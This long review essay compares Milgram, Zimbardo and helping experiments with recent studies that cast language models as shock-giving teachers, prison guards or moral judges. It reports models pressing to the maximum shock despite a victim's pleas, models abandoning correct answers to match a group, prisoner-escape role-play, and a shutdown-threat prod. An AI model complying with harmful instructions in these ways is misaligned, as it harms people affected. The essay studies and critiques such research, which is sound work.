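A participant who suspects that the learner is an actor may not believe that obeying hurts anyone. Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata compared the shocks participants gave with how strongly they believed the shocks were real, but Milgram never published the analysis. Gina Perry and colleagues found it in the archive and reported it in 2020 in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. If belief made no difference, 18 or more of the 23 versions would show this pattern by chance about once in 190 attempts.

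Participants may have reported disbelief because they had obeyed. They reported their beliefs afterwards, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to remember doubting that the shocks were real. The Psychologist describes a study by Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz of interviews that many participants gave immediately after their sessions. Most expressed scepticism that anyone had come to harm, but they already had the same motive by then. If disbelief had been widespread, it would also be hard to explain why so many participants were visibly distressed. Still, some of the 65% probably went on because they had seen through the deception, and their behaviour reveals little about how they would treat a real victim.

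Some researchers also question whether "obedience" is the right word. Robbins, following Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, points out that the fourth prod is the only direct order, and that no participant continued after hearing it. Reicher and Haslam think that participants continued because they identified with the scientific project, but Hollander and Turowetz found little support for this theory in the interviews. Haslam and colleagues also note that on the tapes the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prods.

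Dávid Kaposi and David Sumeghy (2026) reanalysed Milgram's experiments to check whether participants followed the experimenter's instructions besides giving shocks. According to the summary in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026), nearly half of the shock sequences given by "fully obedient" participants broke the rules of the memory test. Some participants read the next question aloud over the learner's protests, which left him little chance of answering correctly and so led to more shocks. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that the 65% may therefore understate people's willingness to give shocks. These participants may instead have been desperate to finish the session. Either way, Milgram counted many people as obedient who were not following the rest of the experimenter's instructions.

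### Language models as the teacher

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) reports the first version of the experiment with a language model, which was used to simulate people. The researchers gave a GPT-3 model from OpenAI the opening of a written record of the experiment, with a named participant such as "Ms. Wagner", and had the model continue it one shock at a time. A program classified each continuation as a shock or a refusal and added the experimenter's next line. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 went to 450 volts. Given the group sizes, that does not differ reliably from Milgram's 65%.

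A model that predicts Ms. Wagner will press the switch is describing a character's behaviour, as a novelist does when writing a murderer. Aher and colleagues were clear about this, since they aimed to test how faithfully models reproduce human behaviour. The result is evidence about a model's own tendencies only if the model would act the same way when it, rather than a character, controlled the switch.

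Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, kept the story format but told three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, that the teacher was extremely agreeable or extremely disagreeable. They ran each story 50 times. Agreeable teachers stopped earlier in all three models, and with GPT-4o all of them withdrew before 315 volts. Disagreeable teachers rarely withdrew. Bègue and colleagues found the reverse in people. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models took agreeableness to mean roughly "good". Conscientiousness, which was also associated with stronger shocks in people, had no reliable effect in the models.

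So the same words predicted opposite behaviour in people and in models, even though these models answered personality questionnaires in line with their assigned character. The results also differed between two releases of GPT-4o from the same year. In the later one, teachers gave fewer shocks overall and reacted more strongly to the description "most agreeable". A finding about GPT-4o may therefore hold only for the release the researchers used.

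More recently, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa described a version of the experiment that used AI agents in a Calcalist interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. The agents included two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. They went to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs and afterwards rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones. Ben-Zion concludes that the agents understood they were doing wrong and did it anyway.

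The procedure does not support so strong a conclusion. When a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers instructed it to imagine that it was human. This told the model that part of the situation was make-believe, so it may reasonably have treated the learner as make-believe too. The later moral ratings do not rule this out, because anyone can say that a murder in a novel is worse than a theft in it. The 79% figure also pools results from several models, so it could hide large differences between them.

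Both teams also removed some refusals from their results. Zakazov and colleagues dropped Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it kept replying that it couldn't pretend, and the Haifa team used further prompting to get models that resisted the role to accept it. This is like leaving out everyone who declined to sit down at Milgram's panel. These choices make sense for using models to study people, but they bias any estimate of how often the models themselves would refuse.

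### Eleven models in eight conditions

Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran the most informative version of the experiment with language models, testing 11 models with publicly available weights. The model plays Alice, who has 12 buttons, while a program supplies the lines of the experimenter and the learner, Bob. Bob calls the first shocks barely perceptible. He finds the seventh and eighth very painful, begs for the experiment to stop at the ninth and tenth, and doesn't respond after the eleventh. Alice must begin each reply with PRESSED or REFUSE and may then add a comment. If she refuses, the experimenter insists, up to five times in a run, and a sixth refusal ends the run.

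The researchers varied three things, which gave eight conditions. In half of the conditions, the software deleted Alice's comments from the conversation, so that on later turns the model saw only the words PRESSED and REFUSE. In half, the software inserted a press on every second turn as though the model had made it. In half, the experimenter's last prod was a threat to shut the model down. Each model had 30 runs in each condition, for a total of 2,640 runs. The table gives the number of runs that ended with the twelfth button.

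| Model | Closest to Milgram (of 30) | Comments deleted (of 30) | Presses inserted (of 30) | All eight conditions (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 29 | 30 | 230 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 20 | 25 | 183 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 30 | 27 | 202 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 7 | 9 | 61 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 | 7 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
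| Mistral Small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 65 of 330 | 105 of 330 | 101 of 330 | 800 of 2,640 |

In the condition closest to Milgram's, the models continued to the end in about 20% of runs, far less often than his participants. Nine of the 11 models reached at least the tenth button at least once in 30 attempts, but only three got that far on average. Kimi-K2.5 typically stopped at around the fifth button, when Bob says "ouch". The abstract's statement that most models "reached or approached the final shock level before refusing" is true of their worst runs, but it makes their overall behavior look worse than it was.

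Hardly any of the models went to the end in about 20% of their runs. That figure is the average of one model that nearly always went to the end, two that often did, and eight that almost never did. Milgram's 65% might conceal a similar mixture, but he tested each participant only once, so he could not find out. A single model's behavior could also vary between runs. Gemma 3n went to the end in exactly half of its runs, so one run would have predicted the next no better than a coin toss.

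Because each model went through every condition many times, the variance in whether a model pressed the last button can be split by source, which Milgram's data don't allow. Differences between models account for about 59% of the variance, the conditions for about 2%, and differences in how the models reacted to the conditions for another 4%. The remaining 34% or so is between runs of the same model in the same condition. Similarly, across the 11 models, the counts in the first two columns of the table correlate at 0.84.

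These figures strongly support the trait view, but the study's design partly explains them. Each count already averages 30 runs, and averaging raises correlations in models as it does in people. The models also range from small ones that fit on a laptop to some of the largest released, and a more uniform group would have differed less. Most importantly, the eight conditions are small changes to one script. Milgram's versions differed from one another much more and accounted for ten times as much of the variance as these conditions did. The 0.84 is therefore closer to a correlation between two school papers marked with a key than to one between cheating and stealing.

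Even these small changes had a large effect on some models. Deleting DeepSeek-V3's comments raised its count from 0 runs out of 30 to 18. Adding the deletion to the shutdown threat, to inserted presses or to both raised its count by between 11 and 16 runs. For gpt-oss-120b, the deletion raised the count in two of the four comparisons, lowered it in one and left it unchanged in the other. It never changed Kimi-K2.5's count. DeepSeek-V3's reaction looks like the if–then profiles that Mischel and Shoda found in children, and an average over all eight conditions would have hidden it.

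Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text. Without the comments, that text is mostly a column of the word PRESSED, so another PRESSED is the natural continuation. Inserted presses also raised the overall rate, which fits this explanation. A simpler explanation is that the comments contained the model's earlier misgivings, and a model that reads them is more likely to act on them. To distinguish between the two, Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose also hiding the record of past actions, but they have not yet run that test. Under either explanation, shortening an agent's history, which developers often do to save money, can make a model continue when it would otherwise have stopped.

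The shutdown threat had almost no effect on average. Models went to the end in 30.8% of runs with it and 29.8% without it. An observer relying on intuition would probably have expected it to have the largest effect of the three changes.

The software also had an unintended effect on the results. If a reply contained neither of the required words in a recognisable form, the program discarded it and asked again, up to ten times. Between 32% and 62% of the replies from the two gpt-oss models had this fault, depending on the condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think that most of these were refusals, though they have not verified it. If so, the program was repeating the question after the model had refused, and part of gpt-oss-20B's apparent obedience would be due to these retries.

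DeepSeek-V3 was also tested in the story version by Zakazov and colleagues. When writing about "The Teacher", it rarely withdrew before 315 volts and behaved much like Milgram's participants. In the other study, as Alice in the condition closest to Milgram's, it never reached the last button and stopped on average between the seventh and the eighth. The two studies differ too much for an exact comparison and may not have used the same release, but each on its own would give a different impression of the model.

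Burton, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports on an experiment in which agents with lower status complied with harmful requests more often than agents with higher status. Pihlakas and Dagohoy did not vary status, so their results cannot show whether the experimenter's rank affected what Alice did.

### Models that have read about Milgram

Bègue and colleagues excluded four people from the game-show study because they already knew of Milgram's research. Researchers cannot apply that rule to language models. Aher and colleagues write that models have "almost certainly" trained on descriptions of the classic experiments, which include the results and appear in introductory psychology textbooks and on many websites.

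Knowledge of Milgram's experiment could make a model more or less likely to obey. A model that recognises the scenario may follow the textbook account, in which about two thirds of teachers gave the maximum shock, or it may refuse because it has learned the moral that textbooks draw. It may also infer that nobody is in danger, since the learner in the original was an actor. Milgram's participants who doubted that the learner was being hurt tended to give stronger shocks. Whether the same is true of models is unknown, because none of these studies measured how a model interpreted the situation.

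Zakazov and colleagues argue that their story format avoids the problem because writing in the third person about "The Teacher" draws out the model's idea of how such a person would behave, rather than what psychology papers describe as right. This isn't convincing, because psychology papers contain many third-person descriptions of how Milgram's teachers behaved, and a model could get its idea of such a teacher from them. Pihlakas and Dagohoy changed the names and the number of buttons, but their experimenter still uses lines very close to Milgram's prods.

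Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, designed a better check and applied it to other classic experiments, including Solomon Asch's study of conformity. In Asch's study, people judge the length of lines after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. Bose tested three models on the textbook line task and on an equivalent task with invented symbols, each with and without a statement that it was a replication of Asch. Without the statement, none of the models followed the group more than about 1% of the time. With it, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83.3% of trials on the textbook task and 39.2% on the invented one. In some replies, the model gave the correct answer and then overrode it to agree with the group. The two Llama models stayed near zero throughout.

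A researcher who had run only the version that names Asch would have concluded that gpt-oss-120B has a strong tendency to conform. The model seems instead to have been doing what a participant in that experiment is supposed to do. Alternatively, the label may simply have acted as an instruction, since the word "conformity" suggests the expected behaviour. Bose has not yet tested a false label, which would help show whether the model recognised the experiment or followed the wording of the label.

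Another of Bose's findings suggests that changing the surface details is not always enough. People tend to prefer a sure thing when a choice is described in terms of gains, and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. When the experiment was named, gpt-oss-120B showed this effect more strongly on an invented problem (79 percentage points) than on the textbook one (62 points). The model had never seen the invented problem, so it can't have been repeating a memorised figure, but it may have learned how such experiments usually turn out and applied that to new material.

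Bose did not run Milgram's experiment, and recall of its result cannot explain the pattern in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's results. All 11 of their models were presumably trained on accounts of the experiment, yet their rates ranged from 0% to 93% in the same condition, and deleting DeepSeek-V3's comments did not change what it had learned about Milgram in training. But models may differ in whether they recognise the experiment and in how they respond when they do. If so, some of the 59% attributed to differences in willingness to harm comes from differences in how models respond to a famous story. Aher and colleagues took a step towards separating the two by writing a new obedience scenario with a different setting. Running such a scenario on the same 11 models would show whether LFM2 still goes to the end and Kimi still stops without Milgram's script to follow.

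## The Stanford prison and helping experiments, with people and with language models

Milgram's teachers usually had an experimenter beside them who told them to go on. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford University, wanted to test how a social role affects behavior without such orders. His team built a mock prison in a university basement and advertised for men to join a study of prison life for $15 a day. According to Simply Psychology's *Zimbardo Stanford Prison Experiment*, 75 men applied, and the researchers used interviews and personality tests to pick the 24 who seemed most stable and mature. They randomly assigned the men to be guards or prisoners, and the study ran with eleven guards and ten prisoners. Zimbardo had planned for two weeks but stopped after six days. By then some guards were humiliating the prisoners, and several prisoners had left.

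Haney, Banks and Zimbardo, in *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*, argued that the guards' dispositions could not explain their behavior, because the researchers had selected a uniform, "normal" group and assigned the roles at random. They also reported that many participants stopped distinguishing themselves from their roles. The British Psychological Society's *Newly analysed recording challenges Zimbardo’s account of his infamous prison experiment* quotes Zimbardo's summary that the guards became brutal "as a natural consequence of being in the uniform of a 'guard'".

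Random assignment supports part of this argument. If the guards were no crueller than the prisoners beforehand, something about how the researchers treated the two groups must have made them behave differently. But the researchers gave the guards a uniform, power over other people and instructions from a psychologist together. No comparison group of guards had the uniform without the instructions, so the experiment could not show which of these mattered.

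### What the researchers told the guards

The guards turned out to have received considerable instruction. Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* (2025) describes a briefing on the Saturday before the study, at which the guards were essentially told to make the prisoners' lives miserable. Zimbardo gave them riot batons borrowed from the local police. In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’* describes an 18-minute recording in the archive, in which David Jaffe, the member of Zimbardo's team who played the warden, talks with a reluctant guard. Prison Legal News quotes Jaffe telling the guard that "every guard is going to be what we call a 'tough guard'".

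Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, used this archive and interviews with 15 participants to question the study's scientific merit. Much of the criticism concerns demand characteristics, which are cues that let participants work out what a researcher hopes to see. Participants who want to be good subjects may then behave that way. Macmillan Learning suggests that the guards thought of themselves as the experimenters' assistants and the prisoners knew they were research subjects, and that these were the important roles, not "guard" and "prisoner". On this reading, the situation was still powerful, but it was more like Milgram's than Zimbardo had claimed.

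Zimbardo replied in 2018 that he had forbidden the guards to hit anyone and had given them no detailed instructions on how to do the job. He argued that the criticisms left his main conclusion about the power of situations intact. He had a point, because an instruction to be tough does not specify any particular humiliation, and some guards must have thought of those themselves. However, this makes the differences between guards harder to ignore. The University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* recounts that some guards played their role zealously, while others sympathised with the prisoners and smuggled in food and cigarettes, and one quit. They all had the same role, so it cannot explain why they behaved so differently from one another.

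The volunteers may also have been unusual. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two newspaper advertisements, one for "a psychological study of prison life" and an identical one without the words "of prison life". People who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism and related traits, and lower on empathy and altruism. Random assignment can't correct for this self-selection, since it would have affected guards and prisoners alike. Haney and Zimbardo objected that their own tests had found nothing unusual about the Stanford volunteers. Carnahan and McFarland did not put anyone in a prison, so they showed that such an advertisement attracts a somewhat different group but not that the difference caused the cruelty.

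Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a mock prison with the BBC and reported a very different outcome in 2006. They assigned 15 men to be guards or prisoners but did not coach the guards to be harsh. The guards never took to their role and were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners eventually overthrew them. The guards and prisoners then set up a commune together. When it began to fail, some participants proposed a much harsher regime, and the study ended after eight days. Zimbardo dismissed the study as closer to reality television than to science, because the men knew that cameras were recording them for broadcast.

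Guards who work together copy and restrain one another, so Stanford's eleven guards and the BBC's handful amount to one observation per prison. The BBC's peaceful guards are enough to refute the claim that brutality follows naturally from the uniform. This one case can't show how often brutality would follow, or which of the many differences between the two prisons led to the different outcomes. The BBC researchers say in *Time to change the story*, published in The Psychologist, that exposing the flaws in Zimbardo's account still leaves open why some of his guards turned brutal.

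### Language models as guards and prisoners

Researchers can give a language model a role with or without coaching it on how to play the part. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model play a guard and a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The instructions always gave the guard the goal of keeping order and control. They could also describe the guard as abusive or respectful and the prisoner as rebellious or peaceful, or leave either personality blank. Each of the five models tested produced 400 conversations, each 19 messages long.

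In 73% of Mixtral's conversations and 91% of Mistral's, an agent spoke out of turn or the two agents swapped roles, for instance with the prisoner starting to talk as the guard. The researchers excluded both models, which left 993 usable conversations from Llama 3, Command R and Orca 2.

A classifier then labelled each message as toxic or not. Compared with a blank personality, describing the guard as abusive raised the share of toxic messages in a conversation by about 25 percentage points, and describing it as respectful lowered the share by about 12. Describing the prisoner as rebellious raised it by about 10 points. The prisoner's goal had little effect on toxicity but a large effect on success. Llama 3's prisoners won extra yard time in 65% of conversations but talked their way out of prison in only 3%.

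These results suggest that coaching matters a great deal, as Zimbardo's critics would expect. But some hostility appeared even when the instructions said nothing about personality, and Campedelli and colleagues conclude that assigning the roles was enough to produce it, which is close to what Zimbardo said about the uniform. To support that conclusion, they would need to measure how toxic the same models are in conversations without a hierarchy, such as between two colleagues who want the same meeting room. As with Milgram's "Ms. Wagner", a model may also write hostile lines only because prison scenes in books and films contain them.

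In some conversations the researchers told the agents that they were in a study inspired by Zimbardo's. This had only a minor effect on toxicity, whereas naming Asch's experiment had a large effect on one of Bose's models. Zimbardo reported that the guards' aggression grew daily, but toxicity in the models' conversations usually stayed level or peaked early and then declined. The comparison is weak, though, because the conversations lasted nineteen messages and the Stanford experiment lasted six days, and because the Stanford guards had colleagues to imitate.

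The toxicity rates are now mainly of historical interest, since they were measured on open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. The comparison between coached and uncoached guards is still worth repeating with current agents, because companies routinely give agents job titles and personalities in the system prompt.

### Seminarians in a hurry

Participants in the best-known experiments on helping received no coaching and did not know that the experiment had started. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk. Some were assigned the topic of which jobs suit seminary graduates, and others the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials walk past an injured man and a member of a despised group stops to help. An assistant then sent each student to the next building to record the talk, telling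 some that they were already late, some to go right over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

Of the students with time to spare, 63% helped in some way, compared with 45% of those told to go right over and 10% of those who were late. Only 40 students provided usable data and 16 of them helped, so these famous percentages must represent 5 of 8, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10 students. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but its size is much less certain, since two more helpers among the late students would have tripled their rate to 30%.

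People remember Darley and Batson's experiment for the irony that some students walked past a man in need on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan. A few literally stepped over him. Of the students assigned the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those assigned a talk on jobs. Darley and Batson report that this difference was not significant, though they acknowledge that it leaned toward more helping. Readers easily take this to mean that the topic made no difference, but the experiment was too small to show whether thinking about kindness makes people kinder. With groups of 19 and 21, the 24-point gap is compatible with anything from a slight decrease in helping to an increase of more than 50 points.

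The study was also too small to show much about traits. The students had filled in questionnaires about their religious outlook, and three scales from these had almost no correlation with whether a student helped. But with 40 people, a true correlation of 0.30, Mischel's ceiling, would reach statistical significance a little less than half the time. The scales also did not measure how kind or helpful the students generally were, and, as in Milgram's experiments, each person had only one chance to act.

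The way students helped did seem to depend on personality. Some accepted the man's assurance that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. Others would not leave him alone, and insisted on taking him for coffee or telling him about the strength to be found in Christ. Among the 16 helpers, those who saw religion as an open-ended search were less likely to insist (a correlation of about −0.54). Darley and Batson suggest that people decide whether to help in an instant, so the situation is likely to determine that choice, while how they help involves more decisions and leaves more room for personality. This explanation fits Mischel's distinction between strong and weak situations, but Darley and Batson proposed it only after seeing the data, and 16 people are too few to confirm it.

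The hurried students were rushing because an assistant was waiting for them, so stopping for one person meant letting another down. Darley and Batson attribute their failure to stop to "conflict, rather than callousness". Some students also said afterwards that they had noticed the man but had not realised at the time that he might need help. They could have cared about people in distress and still walked past one because they interpreted the scene differently, as the children at Mischel and Shoda's camp may have done.

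### A dime in a phone booth

A smaller cue seemed to have an even larger effect. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin published an experiment in which they left a dime in the coin return of some shopping mall payphones and none in others. As each caller walked away, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

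These figures amount to a correlation of about 0.85 between finding a coin and helping, twice as large as the effects that Funder and Ozer calculated for the most famous experiments in social psychology. So large an effect in a sample of 41 people needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Blevins and Murphy repeated the experiment in 1974 and found no effect. Six of the 15 participants who found a dime helped, as did 15 of the 35 who didn't.

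Among people who didn't find a dime, 4% helped in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Some other difference between the two experiments, perhaps the malls or how the woman dropped her papers, may have mattered more than the coin, and nobody had set out to measure it. The second study was also small, so it rules out an effect as large as the original but not a smaller one.

Isen and Levin had reported a similar effect in a follow-up, in which callers found an apparently lost letter that they could post. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Weyant and Clark's 1976 attempt to replicate this also failed, with 12 of 54 people with a dime posting the letter, compared with 15 of 52 without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) nevertheless cites many other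 studies in which mood influenced helping. Good moods probably make people somewhat more helpful, but the dime experiment is poor evidence that a trivial event can get almost everyone to help when they otherwise would not.

The behaviour of other people is a less trivial cue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1969 experiment in which participants heard a crash from the next room, followed by a woman's cries of pain. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Fifty years later, Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security-camera recordings of 219 aggressive incidents in public places and found that at least one bystander stepped in during 91% of them. The two findings are compatible because, on average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four of them intervened. A victim in a crowd can therefore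 usually expect help even though most people in the crowd do nothing.

### Irrelevant passages before moral questions

Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without an irrelevant cue, whereas Isen and Levin could not observe what the same caller would have done without the dime. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Andrew Shaw and colleagues collected 30 short texts and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. One pleasant text describes a leisurely Saturday breakfast, a neutral one describes untangling a hairdo after a party, and an unpleasant one describes a foul-smelling drunk who grabs "you" by the sleeve at a station. They excluded events as serious as a death in the family, which might reasonably excuse someone from their usual duties.

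They placed these texts before moral questions and gave the combined prompts to four models. Three were small, with about three or four billion weights each (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B), and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each permitted answer instead of collecting answers.

On 680 ambiguous dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide, the texts moved the probability of a given answer by between 10 and 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the kind of text. The emotional tone of the text made little difference. GPT-4.1's answers moved by 10.2 points after a neutral text, 10.3 after a pleasant one and 11.4 after an unpleasant one. The shifts went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so GPT-4.1's average probability of choosing the first option stayed between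 66% and 70%. A tester who looked only at this average would have missed the changes in its answers to individual dilemmas.

Another 687 dilemmas had a clear answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Llama did worst on these, with its average probability of choosing the right action falling from 96% with no text to 66% after an unpleasant one. A neutral text also reduced it to 75%, so about two thirds of the drop came from adding any text. Gemma and Qwen lost two or three points after unpleasant texts, and GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 98.6%. GPT-4.1 came first and Llama last under every kind of text, which is some evidence of rank-order consistency, even though Llama's score changed a lot.

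That order disappeared when the models judged other people's conduct. The researchers asked the models whether the behaviour in 500 everyday situations was good, acceptable or wrong. The table gives the average probability of the verdict "It's wrong".

| Model | No text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 86.5% |
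| Qwen3 4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 75.4% |

Gemma was the most lenient judge after a pleasant text and the harshest after an unpleasant one, when it condemned nearly everything. Llama was the most lenient with no text but slightly the harshest after a pleasant one. Which model counts as "judgemental" depends on the text it was given. Emotion had a much larger effect here than in the dilemmas, even for GPT-4.1, whose figure was 25 points higher after unpleasant texts than after neutral ones. Part of the reason may be that the researchers placed the text in the system prompt for this test but in the question itself for the dilemmas, and a model may give more weight to a system prompt.

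The models may not have been making a moral mistake. The texts describe things that happen to "you", and the dilemmas then continue with "Later" and ask what "you" would do. A model could reasonably treat this as one story and predict how its main character would behave after a bad day. Qwen's written reasoning sometimes did this, and included the idea that a dirty roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. If so, its answer is partly a prediction about a person, and possibly an accurate one. But telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger for Gemma and Llama. The instruction should have helped if the models had only misunderstood the task.

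The forced choice makes the results harder to apply to agents. In the dilemmas, the models could answer only A or B, and the instructions forbade them to begin with "I cannot", so they could not ask a question or object to both options. A shift in probability also may not change the answer. If an unpleasant text lowers a model's probability of the right answer from 95% to 65%, software that always takes the most probable answer will still return the right one, while software that samples answers according to their probability will return the wrong one seven times as often. An agent that can read files and write to colleagues before it acts might recover from a bad first inclination or build on it.

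GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is the strongest model in the study but well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Unpleasant texts hardly affected its choices in clear dilemmas but raised its rate of "wrong" verdicts by more than 30 points, so its results don't clearly show what a stronger model would do. Within model families, larger versions tended to be slightly less sensitive, though some were more sensitive. Letting Qwen reason before it answered did not help much. The researchers say it is unclear how far their findings extend to larger and more capable models.

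## The philosophical argument against character traits

Aristotle held that good character is "firm and unchangeable", and that good people never do anything hateful, even when misfortune has ruined their happiness. Virtue ethics, the tradition he began, starts from what a good person is like, whereas its main rivals start from moral rules or the consequences of actions. The philosophers Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, and Gilbert Harman, in 1999 and 2000, used the experiments on obedience and helping to argue that hardly anyone has the kind of character Aristotle described. Harman's argument was the more sweeping. Sreenivasan (2013), in *The situationist critique of virtue ethics*, calls the two philosophical situationists, to distinguish them from the psychologists they relied on, who made no claims about ethics.

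Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Virtue ethics needs people to have global traits such as honesty and compassion, or at least to be able to acquire them.
2. People with a global trait would reliably behave accordingly across the many kinds of situation that call for it, including difficult ones.
3. In experiments, people's behaviour varies a great deal between such situations, often because of details with no moral importance.
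4. Therefore global traits are rare or absent, and virtue ethics depends on a mistaken psychology.

Doris accepts that this would not refute virtue ethics as an account of how people ought to live, since a theory can describe people inaccurately and still give them the right goal. But Aristotle also meant his ethics to help people become good, and Doris thinks a more accurate psychology would help more with that.

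The word "reliably" needs a threshold. Doris requires only that people with the trait show the behaviour with a probability "markedly above chance", and he lets the figure vary from trait to trait (*Character and Consistency*, in *Lack of Character*, 2002). He also requires some of the situations to be hard enough that many people fail in them. Someone who returns a dropped wallet while its owner is watching has given little evidence of honesty, because nearly anybody would do the same.

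### Harman's denial and Doris's local traits

Harman wrote in 1999 that there is "no empirical basis for the existence of character traits". If they do not exist, he argued, nobody can become virtuous by trying to develop them. He attributed the everyday belief in character to the fundamental attribution error, in which people overlook the situation when they explain behaviour. Clarke replies in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that there are good reasons to doubt that this error, which psychologists observed in experiments, pervades ordinary judgements of people.

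In *Skepticism about Character Traits*, Harman (2009) settled on the weaker claim that social psychology undermines our confidence that character traits obviously exist, though it does not demonstrate that there are none. He compared people who believe in character because of their own experience to psychotherapists who believe in their own therapy for the same reason. The comparison is a fair warning about casual observation. But Harman also set personality psychology aside as the study of what people believe about character, a description that is hard to reconcile with research such as Epstein's on what people actually did.

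Doris accepts that people have local traits, which are stable over time and differ from person to person, much as Mischel and Shoda found with if–then profiles. These traits can be extremely narrow. Someone might reliably help a stranger pick up dropped papers after finding a dime, and reliably walk on after finding none. Doris calls such a person "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". He denies that local traits like this amount to a general trait of compassion. He also denies that good qualities tend to go together, so he expects the same person to be honest in some settings and dishonest in others.

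Local traits fit the evidence better than global ones, but they are harder to count as virtues. Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, points out that philosophers usually define a virtue by the reasons it responds to. Generosity, for example, responds to other people's needs. "Generosity while fellow churchgoers are watching" adds a condition, but being watched is not a reason to give. A list of such traits might also be too long for anyone to learn. Upton (2009), in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*, defends local traits too, but objects that Doris's case for them depends entirely on how people happen to behave. She argues instead that they let us appraise people accurately. "Partly honest" would describe both an accountant who is scrupulous with clients' money but lies to his wife and one who does the reverse, even though their characters differ.

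### Virtue as a rare achievement

Many Aristotelians reply that they never expected virtue to be common. Michael DePaul suggests that the experimental results are roughly what Plato would have predicted. Christian Miller draws on Aristotle's distinction between virtuous people, who do the right thing wholeheartedly, and incontinent people, who want to do it but fail. On this view, the Milgram participants who sweated and protested but continued to the last switch were incontinent, and their distress may have been a sign of incomplete virtue.

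The reply is sound in that a finding about most people cannot show that nobody is virtuous, but Doris answers that it makes virtue ethics much less appealing. The theory became popular because it seemed to offer a lifelike psychology and a goal for moral education, and an ideal that almost nobody can reach offers less of both. Lawrence Blum, whom Doris discusses, thinks that reflecting on exceptional people can improve us even if we never equal them.

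Doris suspects that trusting in character can also do harm. He imagines someone who is invited to dinner by a flirtatious colleague while their spouse is away. A person who trusts their own good character will go, while one who has taken the experiments to heart will stay at home. When Milgram asked people to predict their own behaviour in his experiment, they expected on average to stop at around 150 volts, and none expected to go beyond 300. Such overconfidence could well lead people into trouble. But an Aristotelian can agree, because knowing one's own weaknesses is plausibly part of practical wisdom.

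Alfano instead objects that rare virtues explain very little. Virtue ethicists have claimed that we need the virtues to make sense of much of what people do, and this cannot be true if hardly anyone has them. He allows that there may be a few saints, and cites as suggestive evidence a study in which Jeremy Frimer and colleagues interviewed 25 winners of a national award for extraordinary volunteering and 25 comparable ordinary people. The award winners were more committed to their own interests and to those of their communities, and better at bringing the two together. But interviews do not show how anyone behaves under pressure. Alfano notes that a proper test for sainthood would require systematically tempting and tormenting the candidate, which no ethics committee would approve.

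In *Can People Be Virtuous?* (Alfano and Montmarquet), Alfano argues that almost everyone wants to be virtuous, so if few people succeed, virtue may be out of reach. But few may succeed for lack of effort, just as almost everyone would like to speak several languages and most people do not because they never put in the work.

### Acts and the reasons for them

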